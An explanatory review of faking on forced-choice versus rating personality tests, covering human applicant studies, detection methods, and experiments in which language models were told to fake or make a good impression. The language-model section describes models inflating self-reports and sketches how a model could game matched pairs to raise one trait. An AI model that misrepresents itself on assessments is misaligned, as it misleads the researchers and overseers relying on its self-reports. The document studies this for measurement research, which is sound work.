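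The format kept the averages down, but it did not make faked answers more useful for prediction. Validity here is the average correlation between trait scores and the outcomes that experts expected those traits to predict, in areas such as health, social activities and cognitive ability. Under faking, it fell to about 0.10 in all three versions, roughly the average for correlations the experts had not expected. Faking also changed how people ranked relative to one another. Honest and faked scores on the same trait correlated between 0.13 and 0.36 for matched blocks, and between 0.19 and 0.31 for ratings.

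Real applicants' answers may retain more of that information. The instructions in this experiment described the same ideal candidate to everyone, so a participant who followed them closely had little reason to answer from their own personality. Speer and colleagues pooled several studies and found that when people were faking, forced-choice scores predicted outcomes better than rating-format scores did. In a 2005 experiment, for example, participants answered as if applying for a customer service job. Their forced-choice scores correlated moderately with their supervisors' evaluations of their performance, but their rating-format scores didn't.

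The advantage therefore seems real but uncertain in size. A small shift in average scores isn't enough to show it, since people who ranked matched statements at random would also produce a small shift. Researchers have to check whether the scores still rank people in roughly the right order or predict something about them.

### How applicants beat the format

Blocks that mix desirable and undesirable statements are the easiest to fake. Fuechtenhans and Brown (2022) studied how people think through forced-choice answers when they have a reason to fake. Participants generally found mixed blocks easier and less mentally demanding than blocks whose statements were matched on desirability. This makes sense, since someone who wants to look good can choose "I warm up to others quickly" over "I dislike myself" without thinking about which is true.

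Matched blocks require the faker to know more about the job. Statements that are equally desirable in general may not be equally desirable to a particular employer. "Am always prepared" and "Feel comfortable around people" might get the same rating from the public, but a firm hiring a bookkeeper will probably care more about preparation. Cao and Drasgow found that scores were inflated more on job-relevant traits, which suggests that applicants take advantage of these differences.

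In the experiment by Wetzel and colleagues, psychology students raised their conscientiousness scores on the matched version by 0.92 standard deviations, about twice as much as the whole group. Matching therefore gave less protection against faking by the people for whom the scenario was most realistic. These students probably knew best what a psychology department wants. They may also have cared more about the imaginary place, because nearly all psychology undergraduates in Germany hope to do a master's degree.

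More intelligent participants seemed to be little better at faking. Among those who took a short numerical intelligence test, the correlation between their score and the overall favourability of their faked profile was −0.04 for matched blocks, 0.11 for partly unmatched blocks and 0.09 for ratings. However, the instructions told everyone which traits to show. Ability might matter more for real applicants, who have to work that out for themselves.

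Test designers can ask raters how desirable each statement is for a particular job. This works if the test is for a single occupation, but a publisher who sells one test to many employers has to use ratings of general desirability. A statement can also look better or worse depending on the other statements in its block, so designers may need to collect a second set of ratings after assembling the blocks.

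### Matching or mixed keying

To compare people with each other, designers need blocks that contain both forward- and reverse-keyed statements. But a forward-keyed statement usually describes something good and a reverse-keyed one something bad, so these blocks are easy to fake.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, tested how far a designer can combine mixed keying with desirability matching. They arranged the same 60 statements into four versions of a six-trait test, each with 20 blocks of three. They measured how well a block was matched by the largest difference in desirability between its statements, on a five-point scale. Each participant answered one version and a rating-format test honestly. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered both again as if applying for their dream job.

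| Version | Average desirability gap | Blocks with mixed keying | Average inflation, d | Correlation with honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Ratings | | | 0.47 | |

The last column compares forced-choice scores with rating scores from the honest session, corrected for measurement error. Version 1 resisted faking best but measured the traits least well. Its correlations with outcomes such as job satisfaction and well-being were also the least similar to those of the ratings. Version 4 measured the traits well but was even easier to fake than the ratings. Putting a good statement next to a bad one may make the difference between them more obvious.

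A forced-choice format therefore does not protect against faking by itself. An employer should ask the publisher how closely the statements match in desirability and what raters had in mind when they judged them.

Versions 2 and 3 fell in between, and Li and colleagues see them as evidence that a reasonable compromise exists. They recommend mixed keying in no more than about 30% of blocks, as in version 2, and a desirability gap below 0.5 in the rest. Version 2 still had more inflation than version 1 (0.37 versus 0.25), with three more mixed blocks and almost the same desirability gap.

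Participants' relative positions also changed less between honest and faked responses in the well-matched versions. After correction for measurement error, honest and faked scores correlated at 0.81 in version 1, compared with 0.71 in version 4 and 0.72 for the ratings. These figures are much higher than those from Wetzel and colleagues, which were not corrected this way. People who imagine their own dream job may also stay closer to their real personality than people who have to match a prescribed profile.

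Bürkner suggests two other options. Designers could write reverse-keyed statements that sound as attractive as forward-keyed ones, though this is difficult. Or they could drop mixed keying and combine statements with different loadings, since these differences also provide some information about the overall level. However, in Bürkner's example with five traits and 20 pairs, the best test without mixed keying had errors about twice as large as the best test with it.

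### Costs for employers and applicants

Forced-choice scores are usually less reliable than ratings of the same statements. In the study by Li and colleagues, the four versions had average reliabilities between 0.69 and 0.73, compared with 0.84 for ratings. At a reliability of 0.70, the typical error in a person's score is about 0.55 standard deviations, and at 0.84 it is 0.40. An employer comparing two similar applicants would be wrong more often with the less reliable test.

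But yea-saying and habits of choosing extreme or middle answers can make ratings look more consistent than the traits alone would. Correcting for these three habits lowered the ratings' reliability to 0.70. Ratings predicted other questionnaire answers better than forced choice did, but they were no better at predicting facts such as education and wages. Some of the ratings' extra reliability therefore probably came from answering habits rather than traits.

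Applicants may find the forced-choice format harder, which can affect whether they recommend the employer to others or take the test seriously. Schulte and colleagues cite research in which 76% of participants could easily keep three statements in mind, but people also said that ratings let them express their views more accurately. Matching the statements more closely doesn't seem to make reactions much worse. Li and colleagues found almost no differences in how people reacted to their four versions, even though the interviews had suggested that matched blocks take more effort.

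Graded comparisons could reduce both drawbacks. A simple choice between two statements keeps at most 64% of the information in the underlying preference, according to Bürkner's formulas, while a ten-point scale can keep more than 85%. *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, a simulation of 960 conditions, found good reliability and low ipsativity when half the pairs combined a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one, or when both statements in every pair were keyed in the same direction but the combination of loadings was carefully chosen. In two samples with more than 4,000 respondents, researchers at the University of Illinois found that graded answers improved both reliability and people's feelings about the test.

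Matching statements on desirability would still matter with graded answers. An applicant who knows which trait the employer wants could claim that the statement reflecting it fits *much* better, and the extra response options add less information when one statement is clearly more desirable than the other.

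## Forced-choice tests given to language models

To fake a forced-choice test, a human applicant has to know which of several virtues the employer values most. The format might hinder language models less, because their training data includes a great deal of text about jobs and personality tests.

### Chatbots in the applicant's place

Phillips and Robie (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and the writing assistant Jasper two personality tests, a rating test that people can fake fairly easily and a forced-choice test that they find harder to fake. According to Hogrefe, the prompts contained a job description and asked for ideal answers, and the models were compared with students who also had instructions to fake. Most of the models matched or beat the students on the rating test, but most had more difficulty with the forced-choice test. GPT-4 did best, outscoring 99.6% of the students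 on the rating test and 91.8% on the forced-choice test.

If the students' scores were normally distributed, GPT-4 scored about 2.7 standard deviations above the average student on the rating test and 1.4 above on the forced-choice test. The forced-choice format roughly halved its lead, but the students were also faking on both tests, so these figures compare GPT-4's skill at faking with theirs and don't show how much the format lowered the scores of either.

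Phillips and Robie published a second study in 2024. Akhtar, in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?*, reports that it involved 655 business students and tests of integrity and conscientiousness. ChatGPT models again scored higher than the students, and forced-choice items made of whole phrases were again harder to fake than ratings. Hogrefe adds that the models struggled with integrity. Hogrefe and Akhtar's company both sell personality tests, and Akhtar's sells forced-choice ones, so both have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

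Applicants may not be using chatbots this way very often. Akhtar describes a 2026 study in which Dabdoub and Pool examined more than a million applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test. Average scores hardly changed between the 27 months before ChatGPT's release and the 27 months after.

Phillips and Robie tested models that are long out of date, and their two studies measured how well a model can follow an instruction to impress an employer. Researchers who want to describe the model itself need to know whether the forced-choice format describes it more accurately than ratings do.

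### Rating and ranking the same statements

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave six models a 120-item IPIP inventory in a rating format and a forced-choice format. In the rating format, the models rated from 1 to 7 how similar each statement was to their nature as an AI, ten times per statement. In the forced-choice format, they ranked the statements within blocks of three, each statement measuring a different trait. The researchers built five versions of this test with different blocks and presented the statements in each block in all six possible orders. They matched the statements within a block on desirability, using ratings from the same six models, and allowed differences of up to two points on a ten-point scale.

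The researchers calculated a consistency index for each format, with 1 as the maximum.

| Model | Ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The two columns measure different things, so the higher forced-choice figures for every model except GLM-4 may not mean that forced choice is more consistent. The rating index is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap between a model's average on forward-keyed items and its average on reverse-keyed items after reversal. Llama's 0.33 means an average gap of 4.7 points out of a possible 6. A strong bias toward one end of the scale would produce such a gap.

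The forced-choice index is the share of the six orders in which the model ranked two statements from a block the same way. A model that always ranked the statements in the order listed would score 0.50, and one that ranked them at random would score about 0.66 on average. GLM-4's 0.78 is therefore only about 0.12 above the average score for random ranking. The index also can't show whether a stable ranking describes the model correctly.

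Li, Shi and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on a forced-choice test, and most models kept their traits in the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were the most stable, while Llama and GLM-4 became less consistent above 0.7. The researchers conclude that temperature affects forced-choice tests less than ratings, but their experiment doesn't support the comparison because they didn't raise the temperature for ratings.

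They also conclude that forced choice reveals differences between models better than ratings do, but their main example suggests the opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo differed more from the other models on the ratings than on the forced-choice test. Forced choice mostly widened the gaps between traits within each model. For instance, conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal on the ratings, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in most models on the forced-choice test.

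Extraversion was low to moderate on the ratings and much lower on the forced-choice test. Li, Shi and colleagues think the lower figure is closer to the truth, since a language model has no need for parties or friends. But the test gave one point to the statement ranked first, none to the second and minus one to the third, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. If a model ranks extraversion slightly below the other traits in every block, a small difference produces a very low score. Without an independent record of how extraverted the models are, we can't tell which format was more accurate.

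### Fifty personas and thirty pairs

Okada and colleagues provided such a record by inventing the respondents. They drew 50 Big Five profiles at random, with the correlations between traits that researchers find in people, and turned each profile into a five-sentence description of a persona. They used words such as "extremely" and "a bit" to show how high or low the persona was on each trait.

Nine models played every persona: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The researchers collected the answers in December 2025, and all three developers have since released newer models. Each persona answered honestly and then with an instruction to make a really good impression. Both times, it rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale and compared the same statements in 30 pairs. The comparisons also used a seven-point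 scale, from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate).

To match the pairs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times on a nine-point scale. An optimisation program then chose pairs of statements from different traits with the smallest possible gaps. The average gap was 0.03 points and the largest 0.18, much closer than in the blocks that Li, Shi and colleagues used. Four of the pairs show the range:

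| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure | 9.00 |
| Make plans and stick to them | 8.75 | Cheer people up | 8.68 |
| Don't talk a lot | 4.98 | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists | 4.90 |
| Get back at others | 1.03 | Shirk my duties | 1.03 |

The researchers scored both formats with item response models, including a graded version of the Thurstonian model for the pairs, and measured faking as d_z. Testing nine language models on five traits gave 45 shifts per format. All 45 shifts on the ratings were statistically significant and went toward the approved end, but only four on the pairs were significant. Using pairs reduced faking most in the models that had shifted most on the ratings. Larger models sometimes shifted less on the pairs than smaller ones from the same developer.

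Some of the other 41 shifts could still be large enough to call for caution, even though they were not significant. With 50 personas and a correction for the many comparisons, a shift needed a d_z of about 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues treat shifts up to 0.2 as negligible and shifts between 0.2 and 0.5 as a reason for caution. They also report that some models still faked noticeably on the pairs.

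### Why the assigned profiles matter

A test can appear to resist faking simply because its scores don't measure personality. If a model answered "about the same" to all 30 pairs in both conditions, its scores would not change between them, but a shy persona and an outgoing one would also get identical scores. To rule this out, Okada and colleagues correlated the estimated trait scores with the profiles they had assigned. They call a correlation of at least 0.70 strong and one of at least 0.50 acceptable. Ratings often matched the profiles more closely than the pairs did, but most models still had correlations of at least 0.50 on the pairs, so their answers to the pairs reflected a good deal about the personas.

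This check has a gap because of how the pairs treat neuroticism. Okada and colleagues required at least 12 mixed pairs, which combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, because such pairs can give information about a respondent's overall level. The final inventory has exactly 12, and all of them involve neuroticism. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" count as a mixed pair only because calmness lowers the neuroticism score. If we score emotional stability instead, both statements are forward-keyed, and none of the 30 pairs is mixed.

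The inventory therefore says little about whether a persona is better or worse than average on all five traits together. It mainly measures which traits are high compared with the persona's others. Even so, it could do well on the recovery check. Suppose a test measured each trait's distance from the persona's own average perfectly, but gave no information about that average. Its expected correlation with the assigned trait scores would be about

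r = √[(1 − ρ)(k − 1) / k]

where k is the number of traits and ρ is the average correlation between them, with neuroticism reversed. For these personas k is 5 and ρ is 0.31, so r is 0.74. A test that was completely blind to the overall level could thus still reach the "strong" range.

When the models faked on the ratings, all five traits moved toward the approved end, so the overall level changed. As the cancellation argument predicts, matched pairs would hide much of that shift even if the instruction affected the models just as strongly. Matched pairs are therefore more useful for finding out whether a model is more conscientious than sociable than for checking whether it is generally as pleasant as its self-ratings suggest.

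The recovery figures in the comparison of formats also come from the honest condition. They show that the pairs can measure a persona when the model tries to portray it accurately, but not that faked answers still match the persona. In the human experiment by Wetzel and colleagues, matched blocks kept average scores down, but honest and faked scores correlated only weakly. The same could happen with models, and correlating the assigned profiles with the *faked* scores would test this.

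### Unequal numbers and borrowed ratings

The models gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues note that this may have made the pairs worse at recovering the profiles. It may also have made the pairs look more resistant to faking. Scores based on fewer answers are usually less precise, so the change from honest to faked scores varies more between personas. That lowers d_z, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the average change were 0.4 in both formats, but the standard deviation were 0.4 for ratings and 0.8 for pairs, d_z would be 1.0 for ratings and 0.5 for pairs, although the models faked equally. Reporting the average change as well as d_z would reveal this, and doubling the number of pairs would make the comparison fairer.

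Using models to rate desirability is easier to defend, because faking depends on which statement looks better to the respondent, and two of the nine respondents supplied the ratings. These two models' average ratings of the statements correlated at 0.99, which suggests that models from different developers may largely agree on desirability. Both models' ratings of 100 personality adjectives also correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

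Though high, that correlation may not be enough for a human version of the test, because the paired statements are matched so closely. The desirability ratings of the 60 statements have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If people and models agreed on the statements as well as they did on the adjectives, their ratings would still typically differ by about 0.9 points, five times the largest gap within any pair. People might therefore see an obvious best answer where the models had rated the two statements about equal. The ratings also concerned what is desirable in "an adult person", not in an accountant or an AI assistant.

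### Aiming for one trait

The instruction to make a good impression didn't specify which trait mattered, so it gave the models little reason to choose one statement over the other in a well-matched pair, whereas a job description would have given them a reason.

Conscientiousness appears in 12 of the 30 pairs, with a forward-keyed statement in seven and a reverse-keyed one in five. To get the highest possible conscientiousness score, a model would choose the seven forward-keyed statements and reject the five reverse-keyed ones, for example by choosing the statement about getting back at others over the one about shirking duties. It could mark every choice as "much more accurate". Scores on the other four traits would tend to fall, but an employer or researcher who cared mainly about conscientiousness might accept that.

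To do this, the model only has to recognise which trait each statement measures, and the models that Han and colleagues tested were very good at that. Many could also produce a requested score on a rating inventory. They rated statements one at a time, so this doesn't directly show that they could manage the trade-offs between paired statements. But GPT-4 outscored most student fakers on a forced-choice test when its prompt included a job description, which suggests that a newer model probably could.

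All 60 statements come from the public IPIP pool, so the models may also have known the scoring key, though they could probably recognise the traits behind new statements too. To test directly for targeted faking, researchers could keep the pairs and replace the general instruction with advertisements for different jobs. If the bookkeeper's advertisement raised conscientiousness scores and the receptionist's raised extraversion scores, the format would have stopped the models from making themselves look good in general but not from faking the traits that suit a particular job.

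### A preference for left or right

A model that tends to agree with everything can't agree with both statements in a pair, but it may still tend to choose the first or the second regardless of content. *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models understand persuasion, reports that 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options 45 to 58% of the time when the order was random. The other three, Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek, chose the second option 60 to 65.5% of the time.

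The cause may be the option's position or its label. According to *GYROval* (2026), some researchers have found that models prefer a label such as "A" wherever it appears, while others have found that they prefer the most recent option. In the graded pairs, the cause could also be a preference for high numbers, because a high number always meant the right-hand statement. The same preference would make a model seem to agree with the statements it rates.

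Okada and colleagues randomised which statement appeared on the left, so a side preference shouldn't favour any trait on average. Most of its effect would also drop out of the difference between honest and faked scores if it were equally strong in both conditions, but it may be stronger when the model is faking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that when models judge two responses, position matters most if the responses are close in quality. A rude but calm persona answering honestly has a clear choice between "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". When the same persona tries to impress, both statements look equally good, so the choice may depend on which side each is on.

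This would make the format seem more resistant to faking than it is. Choices based on the side would be nearly unrelated to the traits, so the average shift would stay small even though the answers would no longer describe the persona. This is another reason to check recovery in the faking condition.

Researchers can measure how much a model favors one side by presenting each pair of statements in both orders. Suppose a model answers 6 when "Remain calm under pressure" is on the right, which is two points from the midpoint of 4 toward calmness. With the statements swapped, it answers 5, which is one point toward the other statement, about respect. The two answers average half a point toward calmness, and the remaining 1.5 points are a lean to the right. Reversing the numbers in half the prompts, so that 1 means the right-hand statement, would show whether the model leans toward a side or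 toward high numbers.

The effect of option order can be small. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used paired comparisons to replicate political science studies. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Repeating an identical request changed it in only 1.4%, so most of the reversals came from the order rather than chance. The scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.98. However, the pairs weren't matched for desirability, so the effect could be larger on a personality test.

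Models can also avoid choosing. Li, Shi and colleagues found that statements such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training. When a model ranked all three statements equally, they repeated the prompt until it gave a valid ranking, which they acknowledge may have affected how authentic the answers were. The graded format doesn't force a choice because it permits "about the same", but a cautious model can easily use that option to avoid choosing. Researchers should report how often models use it, separately for honest and faked answers.

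### Testing a model without a persona

The persona experiment shows how well a test measures a character that the prompt describes. A model's default character, which is how it behaves without an assigned role, is harder to test because there is no list of correct trait scores. An experiment would need another standard to compare the test results with.

Another questionnaire wouldn't be enough. Contreras asked models about the same characteristics with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two sets of scores correlated at −0.07 on average across models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* offers a better starting point. The study took real user queries, wrote or collected five possible replies to each, and used data from 681 people to identify which replies reflect which traits. It then calculated how likely each model was to give each reply, which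 produced a Big Five profile that doesn't depend on the model describing itself. Human ratings of the model's actual replies could be used to check that profile.

The items should be new and unpublished, and several models that aren't being tested should rate their desirability. Each tested model would answer the items as ratings and as pairs, in both orders, with enough pairs to make the two formats about equally precise. Some pairs should combine a virtue with a fault, even though such pairs are easier to fake, because otherwise the test can't measure a model's overall level. The researchers could score these pairs separately to see how much faking they allow.

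Four conditions would cover the main possibilities: no mention of an assessment, a request for honesty, a situation in which a good result matters, and an advertisement for a job that calls for one particular trait. The prompts for the last two shouldn't tell the model to fake. Researchers would also have to measure the model's behaviour under each condition, because the prompt might change what the model does as well as how it describes itself.

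The sample of models is a bigger obstacle than the questionnaire. Okada and colleagues got 50 different profiles from each model by giving it 50 personas, but a model without a persona has only one profile. Even 25 models would give imprecise correlations, and models with similar training may differ too little for any test to rank them. Researchers could instead train several dozen copies of an open model to behave differently, for example to check their work more or less carefully, and confirm the differences on tasks before giving the test.

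If the forced-choice pairs resisted faking, their scores would stay close to the behavioural profile when a good result mattered, while the ratings moved away from it. If the pair scores did not change but were unrelated to behaviour in every condition, the format would be insensitive.

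## Detecting fakers and warning against faking

Employers who keep the rating format can look for signs of faking or warn applicants against it. The signs include claims of perfect virtue or of knowledge no one could have, odd combinations of answers, and response times. Recent statistical models also estimate how much an applicant faked.

### Claims of perfect virtue

An impression management scale lists admirable behaviour that hardly anyone always keeps up, along with small faults that nearly everyone has. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) gives the examples "I don't gossip about other people's business" and "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". Applicants who claim many such virtues get a high score, and an employer may reject anyone above a cutoff on the reasoning that nobody is that good, so a high scorer must be lying.

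But some people really are unusually well behaved. Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, followed 2,648 people in the Netherlands who answered ten yes-or-no items of this kind every year from 2019 to 2024. After allowing for measurement error, scores from any two years correlated between 0.89 and 0.95. High scorers also described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. They weren't taking the test to get a job, so the scale was probably measuring a lasting trait rather than a reaction to the test.

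A lasting habit of self-flattery would look much the same, because it would also raise self-reported agreeableness. To tell the two apart, researchers need ratings from someone else. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses and concluded that scores on social desirability scales reflect real traits more than a biased way of answering. Uziel (2010), in *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, also found that impression management scales measure distortion poorly, and argued that high scorers are people with good self-control in social situations.

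Lanz and colleagues pooled 41 samples, with 8,980 people in total, who had filled in a social desirability scale and played economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with another player. They expected a negative correlation between scale scores and generosity if the scales measure exaggeration, and a positive one if they measure real virtue. The correlation was 0.04. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales don't clearly measure either and advise against using them.

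The result counts more against the interpretation that high scorers are virtuous than against the interpretation that they exaggerate. If people exaggerate for reasons unrelated to how generous they are, even a perfect measure of exaggeration would have zero correlation with generosity. The correlation was slightly higher when the money was imaginary (0.07) than when it was real (0.02), which we would expect if some high scorers like to look generous when it costs them nothing. Even so, an employer can't treat a high score as evidence of lying.

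Scores on the scales respond to the situation, but a rise in a group's average doesn't identify the fakers in it, because people start from different levels. Lanz and colleagues cite experiments in which a scale detected faking, though the scale that did so varied between experiments. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, two groups of army officer trainees, 57 and 62 people, scored higher as applicants than they did three years later, but they largely kept their rank order. Many of those with the highest scores as applicants therefore still had high scores when they had much less to gain.

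### Why correcting the scores doesn't help

Instead of rejecting high scorers, an employer can subtract the supposed exaggeration from everyone's results:

corrected score = submitted score − b × (impression management score − its average)

Here b is the number of points by which the trait score usually rises for each point on the impression management scale. Suppose b is 0.5, and two applicants both score 6.0 on conscientiousness and two points above average on impression management. Both get a corrected score of 5.0. If the first applicant would have scored 5.0 by answering honestly and the second did answer honestly, the correction gives the first the right score but leaves the second's one point too low.

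Whether the correction helps overall depends on what the scale mostly measures. In a hypothetical pool of applicants, honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, and faking adds an amount that is unrelated to the trait and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The submitted scores then correlate with the honest ones at 0.89.

| What the impression management scale correlates with | Correlation of corrected scores with honest scores |
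|---|---|
| Faking 0.8, trait 0 | 0.96 |
| Faking 0.3, trait 0.5 | 0.74 |

Real scales seem closer to the second row. According to Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, using the scales has generally failed to improve the validity of personality tests. One possible reason is that distortion does little harm. Smith and Ellingson (2002), in *Substance versus style*, described an emerging consensus that social desirability has no meaningful effect on criterion validity.

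Connelly and Chang tested this explanation by combining self-ratings, ratings by other people and measures of performance from many studies. The part of a trait score that other raters agree with presumably reflects the trait, while the part that appears only in self-ratings includes distortion. People with more of this self-rating-only part performed worse, and it would weaken the link between personality scores and performance. Distortion therefore matters, and the scales partly detect it. But the scales reflect conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness even more strongly, so using them to correct personality scores removes much of what the employer wanted to measure.

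The best available answer to the scales' defenders is that the scales do pick up inflated answers, as they claim, but also pick up too much else to be useful for judging or correcting individuals.

### Claims of impossible knowledge

An overclaiming questionnaire asks applicants which terms, people or products they know, and mixes in some that don't exist. Unlike a claim to virtue, a claim to know an invented term is certainly false. The questionnaire gives two scores. Accuracy is how well the applicant distinguishes real terms from invented ones, and bias is how readily they claim to know anything at all. In a simple version, if H is the share of real terms claimed and F the share of invented ones,

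accuracy = H − F

bias = (H + F) / 2

Here are three invented applicants:

| Applicant | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, well informed | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Honest, poorly informed | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exaggerates | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The exaggerator has the highest bias. But the two honest applicants also differ in bias, because real knowledge raises H, which raises this measure. The share of invented terms claimed is a clearer sign of exaggeration, although an honest person may still confuse an invented name with a similar real one.

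The method also assumes that people who exaggerate their knowledge also exaggerate their desirable traits. An aspiring wedding consultant might claim to know an invented style of flower arranging and still answer the conscientiousness items honestly. Another might see a clear benefit in seeming organised but none in claiming to know obscure terms. The questionnaire should therefore work best when its terms are relevant to the job. Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) add in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* that even a successful index of this kind doesn't show what an applicant's honest trait scores would have been.

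### Odd combinations of answers

Person-fit statistics measure how surprising an applicant's combination of answers is. Psychologists first use many people's answers to estimate how likely a person at each trait level is to agree with each item. They then estimate the applicant's trait level and multiply the probabilities, at that level, of the answers the applicant gave.

Suppose an applicant's estimated level of conscientiousness implies a 90% chance of agreeing with an easy item, 80% with a harder one and 20% with a very demanding one. The probability that they agree with the first two and reject the third is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576. The probability that they agree with the first and third but reject the second is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.036. The second pattern is 16 times less likely, and the gap widens if more such unexpected answers occur over a long test.

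Faking only some items could produce a surprising pattern of answers, but so could carelessness or misreading a few statements. A consistent faker may produce no surprising pattern, because their answers look just like those of a very conscientious person. The retailer's applicants who marked every item 1 or 5 were easy to spot only because their pattern was so crude.

### Modelling which answers look good

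Many methods assume that the highest or lowest answer is always the most flattering. For an item such as "I am talkative", an answer near the middle may look best. Seitz and colleagues use this to separate faking from personality. They had 63 people imagine applying for an apprenticeship at a bank and rate how desirable each of the seven possible answers to each item would be. These ratings went into a nominal response model, which gives every answer k its own strength:

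v_k = a s_k θ + c w_k η + g_k

P(k) = exp(v_k) / Σ exp(v_m)

θ is the applicant's trait level and η their level of faking. The trait weight s_k rises steadily from the lowest answer to the highest, while w_k is the rated desirability of the answer. The slopes a and c show how strongly the item responds to the trait and to faking, and g_k allows for some answers being more popular than others. The second line turns the strengths into probabilities by dividing each exponential by the sum for all the answers. The full model has several traits and also allows for habits of choosing extreme or middle answers.

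In a simplified example with three answers, suppose the trait weights are 0, 1 and 2, the desirability weights are 0, 2 and 1, both slopes are 1 and the constants are 0.

| Applicant | Disagree | In between | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on both | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| More talkative than average (θ = 1) | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Fakes more than average (η = 1) | 9% | 67% | 24% |

When the middle answer to an item about talkativeness is the most desirable, talkative people tend to choose the top answer and fakers the middle one. On items whose top answer is the most desirable, the trait and faking both raise the score. These items still give the model some information about faking, because faking raises scores on several traits together.

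Seitz and colleagues fitted the model to a 48-item Big Five test taken by 3,046 applicants for apprenticeships in finance. To check it, they compared 546 applicants who were eventually hired with 365 apprentices who took the test with little at stake. The applicants scored one standard deviation higher on faking (d = 1.00). Allowing for faking made the two groups' trait scores more similar, though most of the differences remained statistically significant.

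Seitz and colleagues' model may have counted some real personality as faking. Before they added faking to the model, the correlations between the Big Five averaged 0.46, which is suspiciously high. Afterwards they averaged 0.19, which is lower than the average of 0.31 in the persona profiles that Okada and colleagues based on human data. Applicants with higher estimated faking scored higher on an intelligence test (r = 0.21), which fits the idea that ability helps people find the best answers.

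Applicants may also disagree with the raters about what looks good. Simulations by Kleinbub and Seitz (2026) in *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ* suggest that the model still works fairly well when they do.

### Does faking take longer?

Researchers have made opposite predictions about how faking affects response times. Fakers might answer faster because they don't have to think about what they are really like, or more slowly because they first recall the truth and then change it to look better. Experiments have supported both predictions.

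*Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* combines them in a mixture model with three strategies. Applicants can answer honestly, edit an honest answer to make it look better, or choose the best-looking answer without considering whether it describes them. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser, 2025) presented an earlier model that assigned each person one strategy for the whole test. The 2026 model allows for people switching strategies between items, and also uses the time they spend on each item to infer their strategy.

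The data came from 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany, who answered 31 items, each on a separate page. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they instructed 72 people to use each strategy.

| Strategy | Share of applicants' answers | Median time, applicants | Median time, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 48.6% | 5.86 seconds | 3.87 seconds |
| Edited | 25.9% | 6.50 seconds | 4.32 seconds |
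| Purely faked | 25.5% | 4.74 seconds | 3.67 seconds |

The applicants' times are weak evidence by themselves, because the model used time to classify the answers and was built on the assumption that edited answers take longer than honest ones. The experiment found the same order of times and is better evidence, because the researchers knew which strategy they had asked for.

These results explain why a single time limit can't catch fakers. If an employer flagged every answer given in under 4.74 seconds, they would miss half of the purely faked answers and more than half of the edited ones, and they would flag many honest answers from quick readers.

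The mixture model does better, but not well enough to accuse anyone of faking. In simulated data resembling the police applicants, it classified 63.3% of single answers correctly, or 58.5% when it did not use response times. Calling every answer honest would have been right about 49% of the time. The researchers advise looking at general trends for a person or an item rather than single answers.

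The model classified every answer as honest for 614 of the applicants. The remaining two thirds had at least one answer classified as edited or faked, but only 17 applicants had every answer classified as purely faked. An earlier review estimated that about 30% of applicants fake, give or take 10 points. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one misclassified answer is enough to put an honest applicant among the two thirds.

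Researchers have not yet shown that trait scores adjusted by either statistical model predict job performance better than the submitted scores. Adjusting scores with impression management scales did not improve prediction.

### How many honest people get flagged

Even an index that looks fairly accurate can flag many honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 300 of them fake, and an index flags 60% of the fakers and 10% of the honest applicants. It would flag 180 fakers and 70 honest people, so 28% of the 250 flagged applicants would be honest. It would also miss 120 fakers.

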